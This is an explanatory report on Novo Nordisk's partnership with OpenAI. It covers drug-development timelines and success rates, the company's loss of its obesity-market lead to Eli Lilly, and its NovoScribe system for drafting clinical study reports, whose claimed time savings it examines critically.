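# Novo Nordisk's partnership with OpenAI on drug development

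## How a drug is developed, and what a language model can do in that work

Novo Nordisk is a Danish drugmaker that sells the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. On 14 April 2026 it announced that it would use AI models from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, across its business, from drug discovery to manufacturing and sales, with full integration planned by the end of the year. Novo Nordisk had lost its lead in obesity drugs to the American company Eli Lilly and wanted to develop medicines faster. How much AI can help depends on which stages of drug development take the longest, and on how much of the work is reading, calculating and writing rather than testing on cells, animals and people.

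Ozempic and Wegovy are brand names for semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug. GLP-1 is a hormone the gut releases after a meal. It prompts the pancreas to release insulin when blood sugar is high, slows the emptying of the stomach and acts on the brain to reduce appetite. Semaglutide is similar enough to GLP-1 to activate its receptor, the protein on the surface of cells that responds to the hormone. The body breaks down natural GLP-1 within minutes, but semaglutide stays in the blood long enough to be injected once a week. It lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes and helps people with obesity eat less and lose weight.

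### From a target to a drug candidate

Development usually begins with a target, the molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the future drug should act on. Semaglutide's target is the GLP-1 receptor. Researchers start from genetic or biochemical evidence that links a molecule to the disease. The review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* explains that they then have to validate the link by confirming that changing the target's activity would help patients. The result is still a hypothesis, which laboratory work can make more or less plausible, but the real test comes years later, when patients with the disease take the drug.

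Chemists next look for a compound that acts on the target. In high-throughput screening, machines test a library of up to hundreds of thousands of compounds. Very few work. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* describes a screen against an opioid receptor in which 51 of 284,220 compounds, or 0.018%, were active. A compound that passes is called a hit, but it is still a poor drug. According to *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies*, hits typically work only at micromolar concentrations and tend to act on other proteins as well. Chemists modify them until they have a lead, which is reasonably selective and works at nanomolar concentrations, roughly a thousandth as high.

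Lead optimisation works on the other properties a medicine needs. The compound has to dissolve, reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and do no serious harm. Chemists design a variant, make it, test it, analyse the result and design the next one, until they choose a drug candidate. The company then tests the candidate in the laboratory and in animals, usually in more than one species, for toxicity and signs of effect. It uses the results to ask a regulator for permission to start trials in people.

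### Trials, approval and the odds

Phase 1 tests safety and dosage, traditionally in a small group of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for the first signs that the drug works in patients. Phase 3 tests the effect in large groups, often against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits its data to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decide whether the drug may go on sale.

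The usual source for the length and success rate of each stage is a model that Steven Paul and colleagues published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2010, using data from 13 large drug companies and internal data from Eli Lilly. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the model's figures alongside those of later studies. One of these, by Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), measured the length of trials between 2005 and 2015. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives newer success rates, based on 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023.

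| Stage | Length, Paul and colleagues | Share that survives, Paul and colleagues | Length, Wong and colleagues | Share that survives, Chancellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 months | 80% | – | – |
| Hit to lead | 18 months | 75% | – | – |
| Lead optimisation | 24 months | 85% | – | – |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 12 months | 69% | – | – |
| Phase 1 | 18 months | 54% | 19 months | 47.3% |
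| Phase 2 | 30 months | 34% | 35 months | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 30 months | 70% | 46 months | 55.0% |
| Submission to approval or launch | 18 months | 91% | – | 91.8% |
| Phase 1 to market | 96 months | 12% | – | 6.7% |
| Target to market | 162 months | 4% | – | – |

The model of Paul and colleagues starts after a company has chosen a target and includes no figures for that choice. From that point, a drug takes 13.5 years to reach the market, including 5.5 years before the first person takes it. Multiplied together, the model's success rates imply that, of 100 projects, about 35 reach human trials, 19 get through Phase 1, six or seven get through Phase 2, and four become medicines.

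The early rows are less reliable than the later ones because companies register most trials in public databases but publish little about their laboratory work. Kimmitt and Vieira list this as a gap in the research. One of the few other estimates, by Pammolli and colleagues (2020), is that only 10.5% of preclinical projects reach trials, compared with 69% in the older model. The two studies probably define a project differently.

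Definitions also explain part of the spread in the clinical figures. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so a drug that fails in two diseases and succeeds in a third adds two failures and one success. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted active ingredients instead. Across 18 large companies, 14.3% of these won a first US approval between 2006 and 2022. The rate was 20.7% for Novo Nordisk and 11.1% for Eli Lilly. Novo Nordisk's rate comes from only six approvals, and Schuhmacher and colleagues warn that companies working on different diseases are hard to compare. Still, by this count, Novo Nordisk's drugs did not fail unusually often in trials. The company tested few drugs, with 29 active ingredients in 17 years against Eli Lilly's 108.

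Clinical development has also become slower. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts its median length at 10 years in 2025, two years longer than in the model of Paul and colleagues. IQVIA, which runs trials and sells health data, says slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between trials slow development down. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

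Most drug candidates that fail either do not work well enough or are not safe enough. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, compiled 36 datasets and attributed 77% of clinical failures to biological causes, mainly weak effect and poor safety. Several of these researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal testing or to firms that develop alternatives, so they have a stake in the finding. But Harrison (2016), cited by Kimmitt and Vieira, found a similar pattern in Phase 2 and Phase 3 failures from 2013 to 2015, with 52% due to lack of effect, 24% to safety problems and 3% to operational trouble. Better planning and faster paperwork can shorten a trial but will rarely prevent a drug from failing.

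### What a language model can do

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write and run code, and use software tools. An agent is a language model that uses these tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human input between steps. Given a question about a possible drug target, an agent can search the literature, download a genetic dataset, write the code to analyse it and return a report with charts.

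OpenAI describes the use of such systems in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), its announcement of a model series for biology. OpenAI says scientists lose time moving between papers, specialised databases, experimental data and changing hypotheses. A model can bring the evidence together, propose hypotheses, analyse data and plan experiments. OpenAI hopes that better early choices will lead to better results in later stages, but it is selling a product, and this needs outside evidence. Scientists do some version of these tasks at every stage of drug development.

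When a company chooses a target, a language model can read thousands of papers and compare the genetic evidence for a protein with the record of earlier drugs that failed against it. After a screen, it can analyse the results, flag likely false positives and suggest which compounds to test again. In lead optimisation, it can compare dozens of variants on potency, solubility and toxicity, and propose the next ones to make. This speeds up design and analysis, but chemists still have to make and test the compounds in the laboratory. For animal studies, the model can draft the plan and summarise the findings. It can also estimate an untested compound's risk of liver damage from similar compounds, but someone still has to run the test.

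From Phase 1 onwards, much of the office work is writing documents. A trial needs a protocol, which fixes in advance whom the company will treat and what it will measure. After the trial, the company writes a clinical study report, a long account of the methods and results for regulators. A language model can draft both documents, write the code for the statistical analysis and check that the numbers in the text match the tables. It can also help assemble the application for approval and prepare answers to the regulator's questions. The company is still responsible for every figure, so its staff have to check the drafts.

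Enrolment is harder to speed up. Software can search medical records for suitable patients or suggest hospitals with many of them, but each patient has to agree to take part, and a doctor has to examine them. Novo Nordisk's main trials of semaglutide for obesity then measured weight after 68 weeks of treatment, and a model can't shorten that period. It seems more likely to shorten the gaps between trials, because companies spend part of that time analysing one trial and writing the plan for the next. Any calculation of time saved has to separate the months between trials from the months patients spend in treatment.

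### Models that work on proteins and molecules

Much of the excitement about AI in drug discovery concerns specialised models rather than language models. A protein-structure model, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A molecule generator proposes new compounds, sometimes based on the shape of the pocket where a drug would bind to its target. These models learn mainly from structures and chemical data, and they cannot review the literature or write a study report.

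Language models can work together with specialised models. OpenAI offers a plug-in that connects its language models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, including some for looking up protein structures. An agent can similarly run a specialised model, read the output and plan the next experiment, though the quality of the prediction still depends on the specialised model.

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a good example of what specialised systems can do. According to *Artificial intelligence integration in the drug lifecycle and in regulatory science*, a predictive program called PandaOmics identified the protein TNIK as a target, and a generative one, Chemistry42, designed a molecule to block it. Going from target to preclinical candidate took 18 months, while Paul and colleagues allow 54 months for the stages up to that point.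 *Redefining drug discovery* reports that rentosertib has since gone through a small Phase 2 trial in China, where the 71 patients tolerated it well and improved more at higher doses. The shorter discovery stage and a trial of that size don't establish whether the drug will pass Phase 3.

Jayatunga and colleagues followed the drugs of more than 100 companies that had built their research around AI. According to the summary of their results in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in Phase 1 but only four of 10 in Phase 2. The Phase 1 success rate is high even allowing for the small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 97%. The Phase 2 interval, 12% to 74%, is compatible with either a large improvement or a decline in the success rate.

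*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing well-behaved molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and there the AI companies did about as well as other companies. Bender and colleagues doubt even the Phase 1 advantage. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, they object that most of these programmes work on established biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

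The changing industry baseline also makes Phase 1 success rates hard to interpret. Chancellor found that the industry's rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and stop weak drugs sooner. A high rate can therefore mean that a company's molecules are better or that it was more lenient in deciding which ones to continue.

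Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a newer comparison that addresses some of this. AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a Phase 1 success rate of 75%, well above the rate at similar companies without AI. Phase 2 success rates were about equal in the two groups, which suggests that the companies using AI were not just advancing weak drugs, since more of those drugs would then have failed in Phase 2. The sample is again small, there are too few Phase 3 results to analyse, and industry-wide success rates have not changed.

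Most of the programmes Roland describes used AI to design a molecule, usually against a target that was already known. A general language model that reads papers, analyses data and drafts documents does different work, and neither comparison measures its effect on success rates.

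## How Novo Nordisk lost its lead in obesity drugs to Eli Lilly, 2021 to April 2026

In June 2021 the FDA approved Wegovy, a weekly injection of semaglutide. The FDA said it was the first new drug for long-term weight management in the general population since 2014. Doctors could prescribe it to adults with obesity and to overweight adults with a related condition such as high blood pressure. In the largest trial, average weight loss on the drug exceeded that on a placebo by 12.4% of body weight, Potts reported for the medical website Consultant360.

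Novo Nordisk underestimated demand for Wegovy. It planned production based on its experience with Saxenda, an earlier weight-loss drug that had sold modestly because doctors were sceptical and many US insurers didn't pay for such drugs. According to Dow Jones' *How Ozempic's Maker Lost Its Grip on the Obesity Market It Created* (2025), Wegovy took five weeks to pass the prescription rate that Saxenda had taken five years to reach. Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, then chief executive, attributed the early demand to a backlog of waiting patients and thought it would settle, but it kept growing.

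### Shortages and copies

In December 2021, Novo Nordisk announced that a contract manufacturer had stopped filling Wegovy syringes because of quality problems (Novo Nordisk, 2021). The company did not expect to meet US demand in the first half of 2022 but thought it would catch up in the second half. But semaglutide injections, which include Wegovy, were on the FDA's shortage list from 2022 until 21 February 2025.

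Patients start Wegovy on a low dose and work up to the full one. Novo Nordisk held back the low doses so that people already on treatment could continue, and its sales representatives asked doctors not to start new patients. The company was still limiting starter doses in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Benzinga's *Novo Nordisk ignored internal warnings on Wegovy launch preparedness* relays a Reuters investigation in which sales and marketing staff said they had urged the head of the US business to delay the launch until supply and insurance cover were more secure. Leaders in Copenhagen kept to cautious sales forecasts.

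The shortage also let in competitors that had done no research. US law allows compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines, to sell what are essentially copies of a drug while the FDA lists it as in shortage. Telehealth companies marketed compounded semaglutide for much less than Wegovy's list price. When the shortage ended, the FDA gave the pharmacies until 22 May 2025 at the latest to stop, but some continued by adding vitamins or changing the dose, according to Michigan Public (2025).

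That August, Novo Nordisk's finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, said more than a million patients were still using compounded GLP-1 drugs. Jørgensen described the copies as "of equal size to our business", according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Novo Nordisk signals layoffs as copycats and pricing hit Wegovy's US momentum*. On 1 April 2026 the FDA was still reminding pharmacies that semaglutide mixed with vitamin B12 could count as an illegal copy.

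### How Zepbound overtook Wegovy

Like semaglutide, Eli Lilly's tirzepatide activates the GLP-1 receptor, but it also activates the receptor for GIP, another gut hormone. Eli Lilly began selling it for diabetes as Mounjaro in 2022 and for obesity as Zepbound in December 2023, two and a half years after Wegovy's approval. The review *GIP in Cardiovascular and Kidney Disease* gives the results of SURMOUNT-1, a 72-week trial in 2,539 people. Those on the highest dose lost 20.9% of their weight, compared with 3.1% for those on a placebo. The difference of 17.8 percentage points was well above the 12.4 points for Wegovy, though the trials enrolled different people.

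Three months after its launch, Zepbound passed Wegovy in new US prescriptions. It had 77,590 in the week to 8 March 2024, about 6,000 more than Wegovy, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Lilly’s Zepbound surpasses Wegovy in new US prescriptions for 1st time* (2024). Wegovy still led by 25,307 in total weekly prescriptions, which include refills.

Eli Lilly had shortages too. The FDA put tirzepatide on its shortage list in 2022, removed it in October 2024, reconsidered during a lawsuit, and confirmed in December that the shortage was over. It reached the same decision on semaglutide only two months later. The earlier shortages, in 2022 and 2023, probably hurt Novo Nordisk more, because Zepbound was not yet on sale and the company was turning new Wegovy patients away. Novo Nordisk later spent billions on production, and in 2024 its controlling shareholder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, agreed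 to buy the contract manufacturer Catalent for $16 billion.

Greenwalt and Glass (2025), in *Obesity Deep Dive*, found that a year after launch, Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound had four times as many prescribers as Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy had at the same point. It must have helped that Novo Nordisk had already made GLP-1 drugs famous. Eli Lilly also began selling directly to patients without insurance, at a discount, and made a deal with a large telehealth company months before Novo Nordisk did either. Novo Nordisk told Dow Jones that it had wanted to resolve its shortages first.

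Wegovy kept its lead through 2024, but Zepbound moved ahead in most medical specialties in 2025, according to IQVIA's *HCP adoption* (2026). By late July 2025, Zepbound led by more than 100,000 US prescriptions a week, RTÉ reported in *Novo Nordisk picks Doustdar as new CEO, shares plunge*. In the spring of 2026, EMARKETER's *GLP-1 obesity pill rivals battle for market share* put Zepbound's share at roughly 60%.

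Novo Nordisk's position was stronger worldwide. It had 74% of the market for weight-loss treatments in December 2024, according to *Novo Nordisk faces stock market bloodbath after weight-loss drug trial disappoints* (Hogg, 2024), and in May 2025 the company said it still served nearly two-thirds of all patients on GLP-1 drugs. But the United States is the largest and most profitable market for weight-loss drugs.

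Sales changed more slowly than prescriptions. Zepbound's sales were $4.9 billion in 2024, according to Visible Alpha's *Eli Lilly set to leapfrog Novo Nordisk in weight-loss drug race* (2025), and forecasts in the same article imply about $9 billion for Wegovy. For 2025, analysts expected the two drugs to have nearly equal sales, at $12.5 billion and $13 billion. Wegovy's actual sales that year were 79.1 billion kroner (roughly $12.6 billion), according to Newsquawk's *Novo Nordisk (NOVOB DC) releases 2026 sales and op. profit outlook*. In the last quarter of 2025, Wegovy's sales grew 17% from a year earlier and Zepbound's grew 123%.

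### The trials that changed investors' minds

Novo Nordisk developed CagriSema to compete with tirzepatide. It is a weekly injection that combines semaglutide with cagrilintide, a long-acting imitation of the hormone amylin, which makes people feel full. Its first large trial, the Phase 3 study REDEFINE 1, enrolled 3,417 people without diabetes who had obesity, or excess weight and a related illness. For 68 weeks they received CagriSema, one of its two components or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The company had expected a weight loss of 25% with CagriSema, but on 20 December 2024 it announced 22.7%. Its shares fell 19% to 601.30 kroner, according to The Pharma Letter's *Novo Nordisk touts CagriSema success, but results miss expectations* (2024), and the company lost nearly $100 billion of market value in a day.

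Drug companies report weight loss in two ways, which makes headline figures hard to compare. One figure covers everyone assigned to a drug, including people who stopped taking it. The other estimates what would have happened if everyone had kept taking it, and is usually higher. Novo Nordisk's 22.7% for CagriSema is the second kind. The figure covering everyone was 20.4%, about the same as tirzepatide's 20.9% in SURMOUNT-1. Investors had hoped CagriSema would beat Zepbound, but it seemed only to match it.

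The company thought CagriSema could do better. In Novo Nordisk's *CagriSema demonstrates superior weight loss in adults with obesity or overweight* (2024), its head of development, Martin Holst Lange, said that only 57% of patients had reached the highest dose. The protocol allowed patients to change doses, and 70% of those on semaglutide alone were on the highest dose at the end. Side effects were common, but only 6% of patients on CagriSema stopped because of them, against 3.7% on placebo, according to Novo Nordisk's *CagriSema 2.4 mg / 2.4 mg demonstrated 22.7% mean weight reduction* (2025). A second trial, REDEFINE 2, tested CagriSema in 1,206 people who also had type 2 diabetes. Those given the drug lost an average of 13.7% of their body weight, counting people who didn't stay on treatment.

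Eli Lilly tested tirzepatide (Zepbound) directly against semaglutide (Wegovy) in the SURMOUNT-5 trial. The trial randomly assigned 751 people without diabetes in the United States and Puerto Rico to one of the two drugs, at the highest dose they could tolerate. *Zepbound (tirzepatide) showed superior weight loss over Wegovy (semaglutide)* (2025), Eli Lilly's announcement of the full results on 11 May 2025, reported an average weight loss of 20.2% on Zepbound and 13.7% on Wegovy after 72 weeks. Nearly half of the Zepbound group lost at least a fifth of their weight, compared with 27% of the Wegovy group.

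Eli Lilly paid for SURMOUNT-5, and the trial was open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. People who know they have the weaker drug may try less hard or drop out sooner. That is unlikely to explain the 6.5-point gap, especially since the placebo trials had already suggested a gap of about five points. Medical records also favour tirzepatide, though by less. *Comparative effectiveness of tirzepatide and semaglutide for obesity management* followed 2,396 US patients who stayed on treatment for six months, and found weight loss of 11.2% on tirzepatide and 8.8% on semaglutide. Six months is too short to show the full effect, and more of the semaglutide patients were on high doses.

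Novo Nordisk then ran its own direct comparison, REDEFINE 4, in which 809 people with obesity received either CagriSema or the highest dose of tirzepatide. The trial was again open-label, and Novo Nordisk extended it from 72 to 84 weeks to give CagriSema more time to work. It aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that CagriSema was not worse than tirzepatide by more than a margin set in advance. Novo Nordisk's *CagriSema demonstrated 23% weight loss in an open-label head-to-head REDEFINE 4 trial* (2026), published on 23 February, reported that the trial had missed this aim.

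| Trial | People in trial | Length | Drug | Weight loss, counting everyone | Weight loss, if all had kept taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURMOUNT-1 | 2,539 | 72 weeks | Tirzepatide, highest dose | 20.9% | – |
| REDEFINE 1 | 3,417 | 68 weeks | CagriSema | 20.4% | 22.7% |
| | | | Semaglutide | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| SURMOUNT-5 | 751 | 72 weeks | Tirzepatide | 20.2% | – |
| | | | Semaglutide | 13.7% | – |
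| REDEFINE 4 | 809 | 84 weeks | CagriSema | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| | | | Tirzepatide, highest dose | 23.6% | 25.5% |

Lange told investors that tirzepatide had done surprisingly well, and that knowing they were getting the more famous drug might have influenced patients. BioSpace's *Novo’s CagriSema Falls to Lilly’s Zepbound in Daring Head-to-Head Test* reports that he also accepted that biology was probably part of the reason. The result is hard to dismiss because Novo Nordisk designed and paid for the trial. CagriSema is still clearly better than semaglutide. The company applied for FDA approval of CagriSema in December 2025, with a decision due by late 2026.

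### A new chief executive and 9,000 job cuts

Novo Nordisk was worth as much as $615 billion in June 2024, when its US-listed shares traded above $140, according to Wu (2026), in *This week in charts*. By May 2025 the shares had fallen by more than half in a year, and the company and its controlling foundation removed Jørgensen.

On 29 July the board named Maziar Mike Doustdar as his successor. Doustdar had joined the company in 1992 and ran its business outside the United States. Some investors had wanted an American or someone with long experience in the US market. The same day, Novo Nordisk cut its forecast for 2025 sales growth from 13–21% to 8–14%. Its shares closed 21.7% lower at 346.9 kroner, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Novo Nordisk shares plummet as 2025 guidance is cut overshadowing new CEO*.

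Doustdar took over on 7 August. Five weeks later Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that it would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs, about 5,000 of them in Denmark, to save 8 billion kroner a year by the end of 2026. The company said that rapid growth had made the organisation complicated and expensive, and that it wanted to make decisions faster. It planned to put the savings into diabetes and obesity, including research.

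### The pills, and the outlook for 2026

Novo Nordisk did bring a pill to market before Lilly. The FDA approved a daily semaglutide tablet for obesity on 22 December 2025, and the company launched it as the Wegovy pill on 5 January 2026. By 23 January it had about 50,000 prescriptions a week, mostly for the starter dose and for patients paying out of pocket, according to the company's annual results (Novo Nordisk, 2026).

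Eli Lilly's competing pill, orforglipron, won approval about three months after the Wegovy pill went on sale. By then doctors had written more than 600,000 prescriptions for the Wegovy pill. Novo Nordisk published a comparison in which its pill produced 3.2 percentage points more weight loss. Orforglipron is easier to take because the Wegovy pill requires patients to go without food and drink for at least half an hour around each dose, and analysts quoted in Axios' *How Eli Lilly became the new king of the anti-obesity drug market* (2025) thought this could matter. Doctors expected to recommend pills to only 15% to 30% of their patients.

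Novo Nordisk's sales grew by 10% in 2025 at constant exchange rates, to 309.1 billion kroner, and its net profit was 102.4 billion kroner. But on 3 February 2026, Novo Nordisk (2026) predicted that, even with the pill, sales would fall by 5% to 13% that year, excluding a one-off gain from US rebates. Analysts had expected a fall of 2%, according to *Novo Nordisk warns of steep 2026 sales decline* (Gronholt-Pedersen, Fick and Jacobsen, 2026).

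Novo Nordisk expected to treat more patients but earn less from each. It had agreed with the US government to lower its prices, and semaglutide's patent was expiring in some countries outside the United States. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, was covering fewer obesity drugs. Competition was also pushing prices down. Bloomberg Law's *Novo Shares Tumble on Forecast for Steep Drop in Sales* (2026) describes this competition as an intensifying price war.

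The next morning the shares dropped 16.2% to 307.85 kroner in early trading, according to The Pharma Letter's *Novo Nordisk tanks on financial guidance* (2026). Later that month, after REDEFINE 4, the US-listed shares traded at $40.20 before the market opened, 71% below their June 2024 level. The February forecast was still in place when the company announced its agreement with OpenAI in April.

### What faster research could change

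Michael Nedelcovych, an analyst at TD Cowen, told Axios that "the better drugs won". Knudsen, the finance chief, called compounding the largest single factor in Novo Nordisk's US market share. Compounded copies certainly cost the company sales, but they don't explain Zepbound's lead very well, because pharmacies were copying tirzepatide too. Zepbound also moved ahead in 2025, when the semaglutide shortage was ending and most copies were losing their legal basis. The trial results fit that timing better. Supply explains more about the earlier years, when Wegovy could have built a lead that was much harder to overturn.

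Faster research would not have helped Novo Nordisk fill more syringes in 2022. Better forecasting might have helped, but the company's leaders did not act on a warning from their own staff. Research also cannot do much about the prices Novo Nordisk has agreed with the US government or the expiry of a patent, except by producing a new drug that patients and insurers will pay more for.

By Paul and colleagues' figures, a drug project that started from a chosen target in April 2026 would reach the market in autumn 2039. If AI halved the five and a half years before human trials, the drug would arrive in early 2037. An entirely new molecule therefore can't help Novo Nordisk win back patients from Zepbound this decade.

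The company could benefit sooner on drugs already in trials. It had the main results of REDEFINE 1, a trial of CagriSema, in December 2024, but the first patient visit in the follow-up trial, REDEFINE 11, wasn't until June 2025, and the company applied for approval of the drug that December. It had to wait for REDEFINE 2 during that year. A language model can speed up analysing data, planning a new trial and writing an application, but it's hard to tell from outside how much of the remaining time went on those tasks.

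Saving a few months on CagriSema would have allowed an earlier launch, but the drug still produced less weight loss than tirzepatide. Saving that time could matter more for zenagamtide if it turns out to be the stronger drug. This newer candidate caused significant weight loss in a Phase 2 trial in people with type 2 diabetes.

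## Novo Nordisk's use of AI before the OpenAI agreement

When Novo Nordisk signed with OpenAI in April 2026, it was already using AI to write up trials and look for new drugs. Computer Weekly's *Novo Nordisk partners with OpenAI to AI-power drug development* traces this work to 2021, when the company set up an AI centre of excellence. By 2023 it was spending more on powerful computers and on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. It was already working with OpenAI and had partnerships with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models.

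During those years Novo Nordisk developed FounData, a database that pools the results of completed trials to help plan new ones. For an obesity trial, past records can show how many patients are likely to drop out and how much weight loss varies from person to person, which helps a company decide how many people to enrol. Ibrahim Kamstrup-Akkaoui, a vice president who works on the company's data systems, told Fattorini of Pharmaceutical Technology in June 2026 that FounData held a good number of its past trials. He said AI was already helping to design new ones, but he gave no figures. He also hopes to simulate whole trials before running them, which the company can't yet do.

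### How NovoScribe drafts a study report

Novo Nordisk's best-known AI system, NovoScribe, drafts clinical study reports, which are about 100 to 300 pages long. Before NovoScribe, technical authors copied numbers from the statisticians' tables and figures into report templates and wrote the text around them. Other staff then checked that every number was correct and consistent throughout. A team under Louise Lind Skov, the company's head of content digitalisation, began automating the copying and drafting in mid-2023. MongoDB, which supplies NovoScribe's database, published the fullest account, *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*.

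NovoScribe needs the trial's statistical output, which statisticians still have to produce, and a library of report templates and passages of text that experts have approved, with rules for what the report should contain. The database stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. It also records each passage's source document, author and date.

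The software then compares embeddings to find the passages that best fit the trial's results. It passes these passages and the results to a language model, which writes the draft. For a section on side effects, the model might receive the approved wording for reporting nausea and the number of patients in this trial who had it. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent facts because it can work from the supplied text and numbers. The model can still make mistakes, such as putting a correct number in the wrong sentence.

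The finished draft shows the source of each passage, and the authors check the text against those sources. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an interface in which medical staff review the text, approve it and give feedback to improve the system. The report still needs quality checks and approval before the company can submit it to a regulator.

Claude, the language model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, seems to do most of NovoScribe's writing. Novo Nordisk runs it through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several companies. MongoDB also lists Amazon's own Titan models and a private version of ChatGPT, and says the team tries different models for each report. NovoScribe therefore used OpenAI's technology from early on, but Anthropic and Amazon both present Claude as the main model. Novo Nordisk has since extended its work with Anthropic to drug discovery,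 under an agreement it announced in *Novo and Anthropic will collaborate to advance drug discovery with Claude* (2026).

### What took ten minutes

Novo Nordisk's staff and suppliers say that NovoScribe cut the time to produce a study report from about 12 weeks to 10 minutes. The third supplier's account is Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, and the three accounts use different baselines.

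| Account | Time before | Time after | Other savings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | 12 weeks | 10 minutes | Smaller team | Claude 3, Titan, private ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | More than 10 weeks | 10 minutes | Writing time down 90%, review cycles halved | Claude |
| AWS | Up to 15 weeks, with 40–50 people | Minutes, with three people | Time down more than 90% | Claude 3.5 |

The headline compares the 12 weeks a whole team of statisticians, scientists and authors needed to compile a report with the 10 minutes the software takes to generate a draft, which is one automated step in the new process. It leaves out the statistical analysis before the draft and the checking and approval after it. Waheed Jowiya, who leads digital strategy for the project, told MongoDB that the models need only minutes and that quality checks take up the rest of the time.

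Jowiya's other figure, a 90% cut in writing time, is more believable. Going from 12 weeks to 10 minutes would be a cut of more than 99.9%, so the 90% figure presumably includes some work by people. If writing had taken the full 12 weeks, a 90% cut would leave about eight days of writing, followed by the review. Anthropic says review cycles have halved but doesn't give their length. None of the three suppliers gives the total time from finished statistics to approved report, or the number of errors in the drafts. All three sell part of the system, so they benefit from choosing the most impressive comparison.

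Anthropic also reports that a staff writer used to complete 2.3 study reports a year, or one every 23 weeks. That is much longer than any of the three baselines. Either writers spent a lot of time on other documents, or the baselines leave out some of the reviewing and rewriting.

At a Reuters event in May 2026, John Dawber, who runs Novo Nordisk's global business services, said the company had historically taken about a year and a half to get from the last patient's final visit in a trial to the first application for approval (Farhat, 2026, *Novo Nordisk Bets on AI to Cut Drug Launch Timelines by Two-Thirds*). Even a saving of 12 weeks would be only about 15% of that time. Dawber said AI was now shortening it by months, but he was describing several uses of AI, including the analysis of safety data.

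A faster report also doesn't always mean an earlier application. A company usually needs results from several trials before it can apply, so it has to wait for the last one to finish, as happened with CagriSema. Drafting the report on CagriSema's first large trial in minutes would have freed staff for other work, but probably wouldn't have brought the application forward.

Jowiya told MongoDB that each day a medicine reaches the market sooner can add around $15 million in revenue. That equals annual sales of about $5.5 billion, which is plausible for a very successful drug (Wegovy sold more than twice as much in 2025) but far too high for most. The company earns the extra revenue only if the launch itself happens earlier.

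The savings in labour are easier to believe. If AWS's figures are right, three people can now do work that used to take 40 to 50, although AWS doesn't say how much of their time those people spent on each report. The software also seems cheap. Wallstreetcn's *Novo-Nordisk A/S* (2025), which relays other media reports, puts the company's annual spending on Claude below the salary of a single writer.

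When MongoDB published its account, apparently in 2024, NovoScribe was compiling about 30% of Novo Nordisk's study reports, and the company expected to pass 90% by the end of that year. The team has since extended it to other documents. According to Anthropic, it can produce the booklet and patient guide for a new trial in under a minute, which used to take months of exchanges with outside agencies. It also drafts protocols for testing devices. Setting this up took several months because the software had to read disorganised data from older systems. The team has 11 developers and eventually wants to automate the whole drug approval application.

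Kamstrup-Akkaoui told Fattorini that the company was in the early days of using AI for its submissions, and that people would have to keep checking everything until AI had shown fewer errors than the manual process. He said this almost three years after work on NovoScribe began. As drafting takes less time, checking becomes a larger share of the remaining work, and a faster model does little to shorten it unless its drafts also contain fewer mistakes.

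Other drugmakers are making similar gains. Aaj News' *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions* (2026), a Reuters report from a healthcare conference in January, found that 13 drug and biotech companies were saving weeks on documents and on finding trial sites and patients. Genmab, another Danish company, planned to use Claude to turn trial data into tables, figures and study reports. Skov told MongoDB that Novo Nordisk was the first company to generate a complete study report in minutes. Even if it was, it is unlikely to stay ahead for long, because its tool is built from commercial models and a commercial database. Executives at the conference said that AI had yet to find new molecules that lead to major medical advances.

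### Gefion and the agreement with Nvidia

Novo Nordisk's drug discovery work needs more computing power than NovoScribe does. Some of that power comes from Gefion, a supercomputer launched in Copenhagen in October 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Denmark previously had no supercomputer built around such chips, and researchers had complained that this was holding them back.

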